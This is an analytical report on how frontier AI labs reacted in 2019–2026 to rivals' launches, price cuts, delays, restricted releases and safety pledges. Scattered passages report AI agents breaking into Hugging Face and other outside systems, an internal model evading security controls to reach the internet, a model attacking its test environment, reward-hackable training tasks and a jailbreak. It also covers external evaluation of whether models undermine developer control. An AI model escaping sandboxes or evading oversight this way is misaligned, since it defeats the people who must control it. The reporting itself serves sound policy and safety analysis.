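OpenAI would have released both o3-mini and GPT-5.2 around when it did even without a rival's capability jump. A lab that holds back a strong model to avoid provoking its competitors would therefore prevent fewer launches than the release dates suggest.

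### GPT-6 Astra and the price war

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which it said was as good as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than the previous Opus. Within hours, OpenAI released two cheaper versions of its own model, Sol and Luna (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

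Neither company could have built its models in response to the models the other released that day. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, so it may simply have been next on Anthropic's schedule.

The prices are better evidence of a response, because a company can change a price days before a launch. For Luna, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026). Fifteen days later, Anthropic launched its small model, Haiku 5.5, at the same prices for requests of up to 100,000 tokens. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) reported that this was 90% less than Anthropic had charged for the previous version. Anthropic had said on September 22 that Haiku 5.5 was coming, so Luna didn't cause the launch, but Anthropic may well have set the price in response to it.

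The flagships followed a similar pattern. Fable 5.1 had cost the same as Astra. Anthropic priced its successor, Fable 5.2, at 20% less than Astra on November 9, which was 67 days after Astra's launch (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

Both companies had other reasons to charge less. They were losing customers to cheap open-weight models, and businesses were watching their AI spending more closely. Anthropic also wanted more customers before going public. These pressures could explain why prices fell, but not why Haiku's new price was the same as Luna's. That could be a coincidence, since the price is a round number.

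### Do launches cluster more than chance would predict?

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the best data on release timing. It tracks models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The paper defines a model as "frontier" if it is in the top tenth for capability at release, and about eleven such models appear each year.

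At that rate, there is a 50% chance that some developer will release a frontier model within 23 days of a random date. GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3. The chance that OpenAI would release one in that time is lower, but the gap is still only weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Gemini 3.

Anthropic earned more than any other developer on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks studied. It released eight frontier models in that period, a median of one week after a rival's release. Its rivals released 22, or about one every five weeks. If Anthropic's release dates were unrelated to its rivals', the median gap would be nearly four weeks.

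Four of Anthropic's eight releases came within a week of a rival's launch. This looks like a response, but eight releases are very few. If rivals' launches came at random, the chance of at least four falling that close would be about 3%. Because the data are weekly, a gap recorded as one week could be as long as two, which would raise the chance to 22%.

A better test would preserve the spacing between each lab's own launches. A researcher would shift all of one lab's launch dates by the same random number of days, measure the gaps to its rivals' launches, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real gaps were shorter than nearly all the shifted ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers have already compiled suitable dates for studies of financial markets. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 frontier releases by five developers, and *Market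 Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 models.

This test can't rule out shared causes, such as a new generation of chips that reaches every lab at about the same time. The order of launches can help, because a shared cause would put a lab's launches just before its rivals' about as often as just after, while a lab that was responding to rivals would launch after them more often. If two labs respond to each other equally, though, only evidence about their plans can distinguish a response from a shared cause.

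Labs' plans matter because building a model takes longer than launching it. Taboga says American companies responded to Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced on July 16, 2026, with rapid product releases. Anthropic launched Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3, but it couldn't have developed the model in that time, so at most it brought the launch forward in response.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two identical labs that decide each month whether to release a new model. In the simulation, a modest lead raises a lab's market share from 27% to 46%, while falling behind by the same amount cuts it to 14%. When releases are cheap, each lab launches one or two months after the other, never in the same month. But OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products on September 22 and again on October 7, so something outside the simulation, such as competition for publicity, must also affect their timing.

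### How long a lead lasts

A single model loses its commercial lead quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier model lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its initial growth, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals accounted for about four fifths of the loss, and lower prices on existing models accounted for almost none.

A lab's lead in capability lasts longer, because the lab uses what it learned from one model to build the next. Zhang and colleagues examined 47 cases in which a release clearly improved a lab's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The lab kept about two thirds of the gain after six months and about 40% after a year. These estimates are rough, since the data are consistent with a lead that halves in anywhere from six months to four years.

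Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests that if a developer with 27% of the market stopped releasing models, its share would fall by 2.07 log points a year. It would lose about a fifth of its share within six weeks and 87% within a year. OpenRouter's customers can leave almost instantly, but large companies with contracts would leave more slowly.

The damage from any one launch is much harder to measure. An existing model's revenue share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods with no comparable release close by in time. Rivals launch so often that the effects of their launches overlap, so even the lab losing customers may not know which launch to respond to.

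### Has competition shortened safety testing?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for earlier models. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, and the length of a test doesn't show how thorough it was.

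The launches after the four jumps add little support for the claim. R1 can't have shortened the outside safety testing of o3-mini, because Altman had thanked the testers three days before R1 appeared. Customers tried GPT-5.2 for several weeks, but they were testing its performance, so the dates of their trials don't show how long the safety tests took. Simo said of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous testing yet for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In both statements, a company is describing its own work.

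Safety tests have also delayed a launch during intense competition. A week after the price cuts of September 22, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that the model had missed OpenAI's thresholds for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI reduced the commercial damage by releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as good at coding and using computers and cost a fifth as much.

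Zhang and colleagues treat safety work and evaluation as part of the fixed cost of each release. In their simulation, raising that cost from 0.6% to 4% of the market's annual revenue cuts each lab's releases from 4 a year to 1.5. A lab under competitive pressure could therefore save money by testing fewer, larger releases, as well as by testing each one less.

To measure the effect of competition on safety testing, researchers would need to know when each model was ready, when its safety tests began and ended, and how many hours testers spent on it. They could then compare launches that followed a rival's capability jump with other launches. Labs don't publish these records. The percentages in circulation for how much testing time has shrunk across the industry aren't based on such data and deserve no weight.

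### What drew a fast response, and what didn't

The fastest responses came when a jump threatened a rival's main product and the public could see the threat. ChatGPT threatened Google's search engine, and Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT. In both cases the threatened company's chief executive reorganised staff within three weeks. Altman first commented on R1 a week after its release, the day after share prices fell. R1's capability hadn't changed during that week, but far more people were paying attention to it.

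How fast labs responded also depended on the kind of response. Labs issued statements and moved staff within days or weeks. They could launch a model within a month only if it was already nearly finished. OpenAI took more than half a year to release open weights. Airlines also responded sooner to rivals' moves that were easy to copy.

These four jumps are famous partly because rivals reacted to them, so they can't show how often a jump gets no response. But in one of them, a developer also ignored a rival. Anthropic never changed the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though R1's output price was about a seventh of Sonnet's.

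Anthropic had little reason to cut Sonnet's price in response to DeepSeek's R1. In February 2025, Sonnet earned 83% of OpenRouter's revenue, even though R1 was available there for much less. Sonnet lost three quarters of its share only after late February, when Anthropic released Sonnet's successor and rivals released comparable models. Other developers mostly kept their prices the same too. In the eight weeks after R1's release, the prices of models that had cost ten times as much as V3, DeepSeek's earlier model, rose about 7% relative to the prices of models that had cost the same as V3.

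Developers usually compete on price by launching a cheaper model, and seldom change the price of one already on sale. Anthropic launched a cheaper model in September 2026, when open-weight models were taking customers from the American labs. In early 2025 Anthropic was keeping its customers, so it could ignore a much cheaper rival.

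## How developers responded to a rival's delay or restricted release

Theories of competitive attack predict that rivals will mostly ignore a lab's delay, and cases from 2019 to late 2026 broadly fit. Labs have copied each other's ways of restricting access to a dangerous model, but there are almost no clear cases of one lab delaying a release because another did.

### Early cases, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. The developers of Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, partly followed OpenAI's example by first giving their largest version only to researchers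 who applied. But in August, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, two recent graduates published their own copy of it and Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted facial recognition within four days in June 2020. IBM announced on June 8 that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, a ban it later extended indefinitely. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

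The protests after a police officer killed George Floyd explain why all three companies acted that month, but not why Amazon, after defending its police sales for two years, gave way two days after IBM. IBM's decision probably made Amazon's position harder to defend. The companies also earned very little from facial recognition, so matching IBM cost little. Clearview AI, whose main business was selling facial recognition to police, continued to do so.

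Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up a race. Anthropic did not announce the delay, so other labs could neither match it nor be reassured by it. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because its executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it was no longer far ahead of publicly available systems.

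Later that month, an open letter called for a six-month pause. In April, Altman criticised the letter and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI had simply not started its next model, so this was not compliance, although it sounded like it. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI in July. The letter is a poor test of how labs respond to a rival's restraint, because no lab had held back first.

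### Mythos Preview and the spread of restricted access

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models off general sale for 63 days, from April 7 to June 9, 2026. In the announcement quoted by Willison, the company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less risky model.

The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described GPT-5.4-Cyber, which came a week after Anthropic restricted its model, as in effect a direct response. But Anthropic had withheld the model itself, whereas OpenAI already sold GPT-5.4 to everyone and restricted only a version that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI's announcement said that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models and that it expected similar ones to be enough for more powerful models on the way, which suggests that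 it did not plan to delay them.

By May 7, thirty days after Anthropic's announcement, GPT-5.5 was on general release, and OpenAI was offering a version with weaker safeguards to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had tested both companies' models on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the test, finished all 32 steps in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. That is too few runs to show which model is better at the task.

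Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed public access to this level of skill by at most 30 days rather than 63, although attackers who used GPT-5.5 still had to get past its safeguards. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in a month, so it probably would have released the model anyway, which is closer to ignoring Anthropic's delay than exploiting it.

Google followed on July 21, 105 days after the Mythos announcement. Google DeepMind (2026) limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, to governments and trusted partners to give defenders "a head start". Its *Fairwind Program* gives early access to organisations such as healthcare providers and telecoms companies for the same reason. Google had been one of Anthropic's launch partners, so it knew Anthropic's approach well. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*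 noted that Google had published no selection criteria or general release date.

By September all three companies were using much the same arrangement.

| Developer | Date in 2026 | On general release | For selected users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 7 | Nothing of this class | Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | April 14 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| OpenAI | May 7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
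| Anthropic | June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Google | July 21 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| OpenAI | September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's most advanced hacking abilities |

The first row is the only case in which a lab also held back its general model. Every lab reserved a less guarded version for selected users, either by copying the practice or by arriving at it independently.

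It is hard to say who copied whom. OpenAI's access programme is older than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic may have learned from it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, much like GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber a month earlier. According to Axios, Anthropic was also working in June on a more standardised programme for vetted users, something OpenAI already had. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models widely once it had the safeguards, so it might have arrived at the same arrangement on its own.

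The timing of Google's restriction, like that of OpenAI's, is consistent with a response to a rival's restraint. But all three labs' models were becoming dangerous in the same way, so each lab could have restricted its model for that reason alone.

Other labs readily adopt this kind of restricted access because it costs them little. A lab loses few sales by withholding the version with fewer safeguards from unvetted users, while delaying the general model would lose sales to all customers. Restricting access may also bring in security customers and earn goodwill from governments.

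Some restrictions also put rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help with developing frontier AI models, citing concern about accelerating AI progress. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to avoid helping competitors. If they were right, other labs had an ordinary commercial motive to respond.

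Tighter access can also mean fewer outside checks. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra before its public release.

A lab that restricts a model's release can still use the model internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report covered a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company kept for internal use. Even if every lab had matched Anthropic's restriction in April, they could all have kept using their strongest models to build the next ones.

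### When the government made both labs wait

OpenAI held back a model that summer, but at the government's request. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the model for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

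According to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, Altman then told staff that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers to comply with a government request. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) dates the release of the GPT-5.6 series to about a month after Fable 5.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both doing what the government wanted, so the episode doesn't show how OpenAI treats a rival's voluntary restraint, even though the dates alone make it look as if OpenAI matched Anthropic's withdrawal.

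Mythos Preview may still have contributed to OpenAI's delay, by alarming officials rather than by setting an example. According to Axios, Anthropic's announcement of the model in April pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. In the week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

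The alarm also worked against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety points out that the company had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, so a Fable 5 whose safeguards failed could pose a similar danger. A lab that justifies its restraint by describing a danger should expect governments to hold its next release to the same standard.

### Two pauses that overlapped

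OpenAI's August slowdown was less voluntary than the Mythos restriction. Astra possibly had "critical" hacking ability, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at that level. OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

Because Anthropic had said it did not need to pause, it looked to outsiders as if OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic was ignoring the slowdown.

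Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, corrected that impression. It disclosed that Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks and stopped some security tests of unreleased models.

| Date in 2026 | What the public knew | What it learned only later |
|---|---|---|
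| July 21 | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI had stopped some research work and would pause some training for two weeks |
| July 30 | Claude models had entered outside systems in three tests | Anthropic paused security tests and higher-risk training |
| August 7 | OpenAI was slowing work on Astra | |
| August 14 | Anthropic saw no need for a pause | Some of Anthropic's training was still paused |
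| August 18 | OpenAI had paused some training, and its largest run was still on hold | |
| August 28 | | OpenAI restarted that run |
| August 31 | Anthropic had paused some training too | |
| September 3 | OpenAI released Astra | |

Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because pausing risky training environments is a smaller step than pausing work on its most capable models. But anyone who classified Anthropic's response in mid-August would have labeled it "ignoring", even though the company was taking a similar precaution.

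Neither pause seems to have been a response to the other lab's restraint. Both followed security incidents in July, and Anthropic's probably began before OpenAI mentioned slowing Astra. The employees' petition on pacing is also very unlikely to have caused the first pauses, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people credited it. The incidents prompted the petition too, and OpenAI had stopped some of its research work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. The petition may still have made both companies keener to publicise the pauses.

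OpenAI did influence Anthropic in another way, by disclosing the break-in. Anthropic writes that the disclosure prompted the July investigation in which it found its own three incidents. The disclosure also showed Anthropic that it needed to strengthen the sandbox, the sealed environment in which a model runs during a test. This passes the response test because Anthropic itself makes the connection. Drug companies responded similarly when they dropped projects after a similar drug failed. An accident at one lab is evidence about other labs' models if the labs train their models in similar ways, whereas a delay reveals a danger only if the lab explains what it found.

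Anthropic's decision to disclose its pause may also have been a response to OpenAI. Anthropic had argued that it did not need a pause, but it revealed one 13 days after OpenAI revealed its own. The July incidents explain why Anthropic paused, but not why it waited until the end of August to say so. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to seem more attentive to safety, and the sequence of events fits that view.

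Google and xAI had not disclosed any pause by September 2, when Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to disclose one. Their silence is weak evidence that they did not pause, since Anthropic had waited a month to disclose its own.

Anthropic's account also described earlier restraint that rivals knew little or nothing about. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after finding flaws faster than staff could fix them. Its reviewers flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could complete by cheating. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That may have set the company back more than some widely reported delays did.

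Late disclosure makes it nearly impossible for rivals to match a pause. OpenAI's two-week pause had ended by the time the company announced it, and Anthropic had resumed most of its training by August 31. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival that wanted to pause alongside OpenAI would have needed to know beforehand when the pause would start and what would end it.

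### What OpenAI's delay cost, and what it achieved

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Anthropic does not seem to have taken advantage of the delay. 爱范儿 observed on August 27 that neither company had released a new frontier model since GPT-5.6, nearly two months earlier. Anthropic had launched Opus 5 in July, but it was cheaper than the company's flagship model.

Anthropic released its next flagship, Fable 5.1, on September 1, with a 75% cut in the price of rereading text the model had already processed, according to 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026). The release came 84 days after Fable 5, and the next version followed 69 days later. If Anthropic had rushed to take advantage of OpenAI's delay, the first gap should have been unusually short. Two gaps are limited evidence, but they don't suggest a rush.

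OpenAI quickly recovered any market share it had lost. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had more than half of the two companies' combined traffic on OpenRouter from January to June, but OpenAI had about 65% in the first week of September. In OpenRouter's figures, Astra had about 13% of business spending on AI after a little over two weeks on sale, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Fable models.

Customers who can switch as easily as OpenRouter's are the first to leave during a delay and to return afterward. A short delay may therefore cost a lab little more than a few weeks' sales if its model is better than the competition on release. A lab whose model was weaker than its rivals' after the delay would find it harder to win customers back.

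The delay also gave OpenAI time to test Astra's safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests based on the Hugging Face break-in and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also credits alignment work that had been going on for much longer, so the delay does not account for all of the improvement.

OpenAI put off its largest training run, but this does not seem to have delayed progress at the frontier much. On September 8, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported.

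There were no reports that Anthropic changed its release plans during OpenAI's 27-day delay of Astra. By September 19, about two weeks after Astra's release, Reuters was reporting that Anthropic might bring forward a new model after losing business to Astra, according to 机器之心. Amodei had publicly called for slower development a week earlier. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on September 22.

### Autumn delays and Anthropic's six weeks

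In September, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of the month, and that Anthropic cut the price of Sonnet, its mid-range model, by a third.

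Anthropic's price cut and the shorter wait for its next flagship, Fable 5.2, were more likely meant to counter Astra than to exploit OpenAI's postponement. Anthropic was already competing on price on September 22, a week before the postponement, and had lost customers to Astra before that. It was also reportedly considering an earlier launch before OpenAI postponed anything.

Anthropic then held back as well, putting off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, so the delay affects development, not just release. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"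 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic backed the delay with other sacrifices. It moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

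Anthropic's delay is the cleanest test so far of how rivals respond to one lab's restraint. Amodei says no security incident prompted it, so it lacks the shared cause that makes the August cases hard to interpret. It is also public, has a stated minimum length and was still in force when rivals learned of it. Rivals could not respond in the first few weeks, though, because Anthropic did not announce the delay until November 30.

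Later that day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The timing suggests they were responding to Amodei, but they had probably written much of the essay before he published his. Even if it was a response, OpenAI would have to postpone a training run to match Anthropic's restraint.

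Rivals also have reason to treat the delay as temporary. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in the same announcement, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier, so it has the money to wait and then resume at full speed.

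Outsiders may struggle to tell whether rivals speed up before January or keep working at their usual pace. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead over a competitor that kept its usual pace. Another competitor might gain as much ground by speeding up, and only a competitor's private training schedule would show which it had done.

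## How developers responded to a rival's safety commitment

Developers have copied each other's safety commitments much more often than each other's pauses, because commitments are easier to match. A lab can publish a policy or promise to admit inspectors without losing customers, and it may look careless if it refuses after a rival has agreed. The copied commitments have usually been weaker than the originals.

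### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These companies may have been imitating their rivals, responding to governments that were asking for similar policies throughout this period, or both.

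In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That October, shortly before it hosted a summit on AI safety, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI described the document as one way of meeting its July commitments and credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies like Anthropic's.

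At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in France the following February. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after Seoul, most within weeks of the deadline. Government pressure explains the timing better than imitation does, because a company that only wanted to copy Anthropic would hardly have waited 17 months and then published just before a summit.

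Imitation better explains the content of the rivals' frameworks, which, like Anthropic's, tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Governments could have asked for something else, such as licences or insurance, and probably chose this design partly because a leading developer had already accepted it. Anthropic's commitment therefore seems to have reached most of its rivals through governments.

The commitment became weaker as it spread. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make its next models safe enough. The companies at Seoul also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits, but each company set its own limits. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, later scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on practice in other dangerous industries. A company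 that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so the companies had not copied each other's strongest provisions. Most companies did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development.

The law now requires some of these policies. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Amodei, Anthropic helped pass the California law and others in New York and Illinois. Meta declined to sign the European code in 2025, but it must comply with California's law.

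By supporting such a law, a lab can force its rivals to match a commitment. But the California law only requires a company to have a policy and follow it, and the company still chooses its own limits. The law may even encourage weaker policies, because a company can now be fined for breaking a promise it didn't have to make. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although it gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason.

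### The pledges of September 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, lab employees published the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare. Senior people at three rival companies therefore already supported having the option to slow down, though this did not commit them to doing so.

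On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which did little damage, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

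His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

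The first step matters most for predicting how rivals will respond, because without it labs can't see whether a competitor has slowed down. Evaluators also need to be present before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

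In response to Amodei's announcement, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman promised evaluators the same employee-like access, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). The timestamps encoded in their X post IDs show that Musk replied about an hour after the announcement, Altman after two and a half hours, and Hassabis after nine.

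Altman's support for pacing is weak evidence of how he responds to Anthropic, because he had said something similar in July and the Hugging Face break-in had given him and Amodei the same reason for concern. His promise about evaluators is much better evidence, because he made it the same day and repeated Amodei's wording, which a shared cause can't easily explain. The promise is probably the clearest case so far of one lab's leader matching another's safety commitment.

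The speed of the reply also suggests that making the promise required little of OpenAI. Unless Altman had seen the essay beforehand, OpenAI could not have decided in two and a half hours whom to admit, what to show them or what they could publish.

### What the evaluators were allowed to see

Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what such access should involve. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions: independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's highly privileged staff.

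OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

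Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish results about internal-only models, but the board's safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce also expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

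METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He considers the programme worthwhile but well short of what Altman promised.

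Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule could discourage the people with the most worrying things to report from coming forward.

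OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The best available comparison is METR's work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. The table compares the two companies on some of the letter's conditions.

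| Condition | OpenAI's pilot | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Several organisations | Four | One |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment | METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models |
| Redaction only for listed reasons, such as security and privacy | OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
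| Access like that of highly privileged staff | Selected models and records, and no Slack | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but not unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |

By these measures, Anthropic had not clearly delivered employee-like access either. METR started there a month before Amodei's essay, so its terms may differ from those Anthropic intends to offer in future. But the early start means part of what Amodei presented as a new commitment was already under way.

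OpenAI, like Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already given METR access to its most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's new agreements put outside staff on its premises for longer and let them examine more of the training process than that exercise did. OpenAI therefore matched Anthropic in part, by extending an existing practice.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced similar programmes. Google and Meta had taken part in METR's exercise earlier in the year, but xAI had not. Musk was the first of the three leaders to endorse Amodei's essay, but xAI seems to have done the least in response.

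### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after the essay, the heads of rival labs signed the same accord. The signatories included President Trump, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

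As China National Radio (2026) summarises the text, each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor its models and prevent them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that keeps those controls working and fixes problems.
- An independent outside body that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

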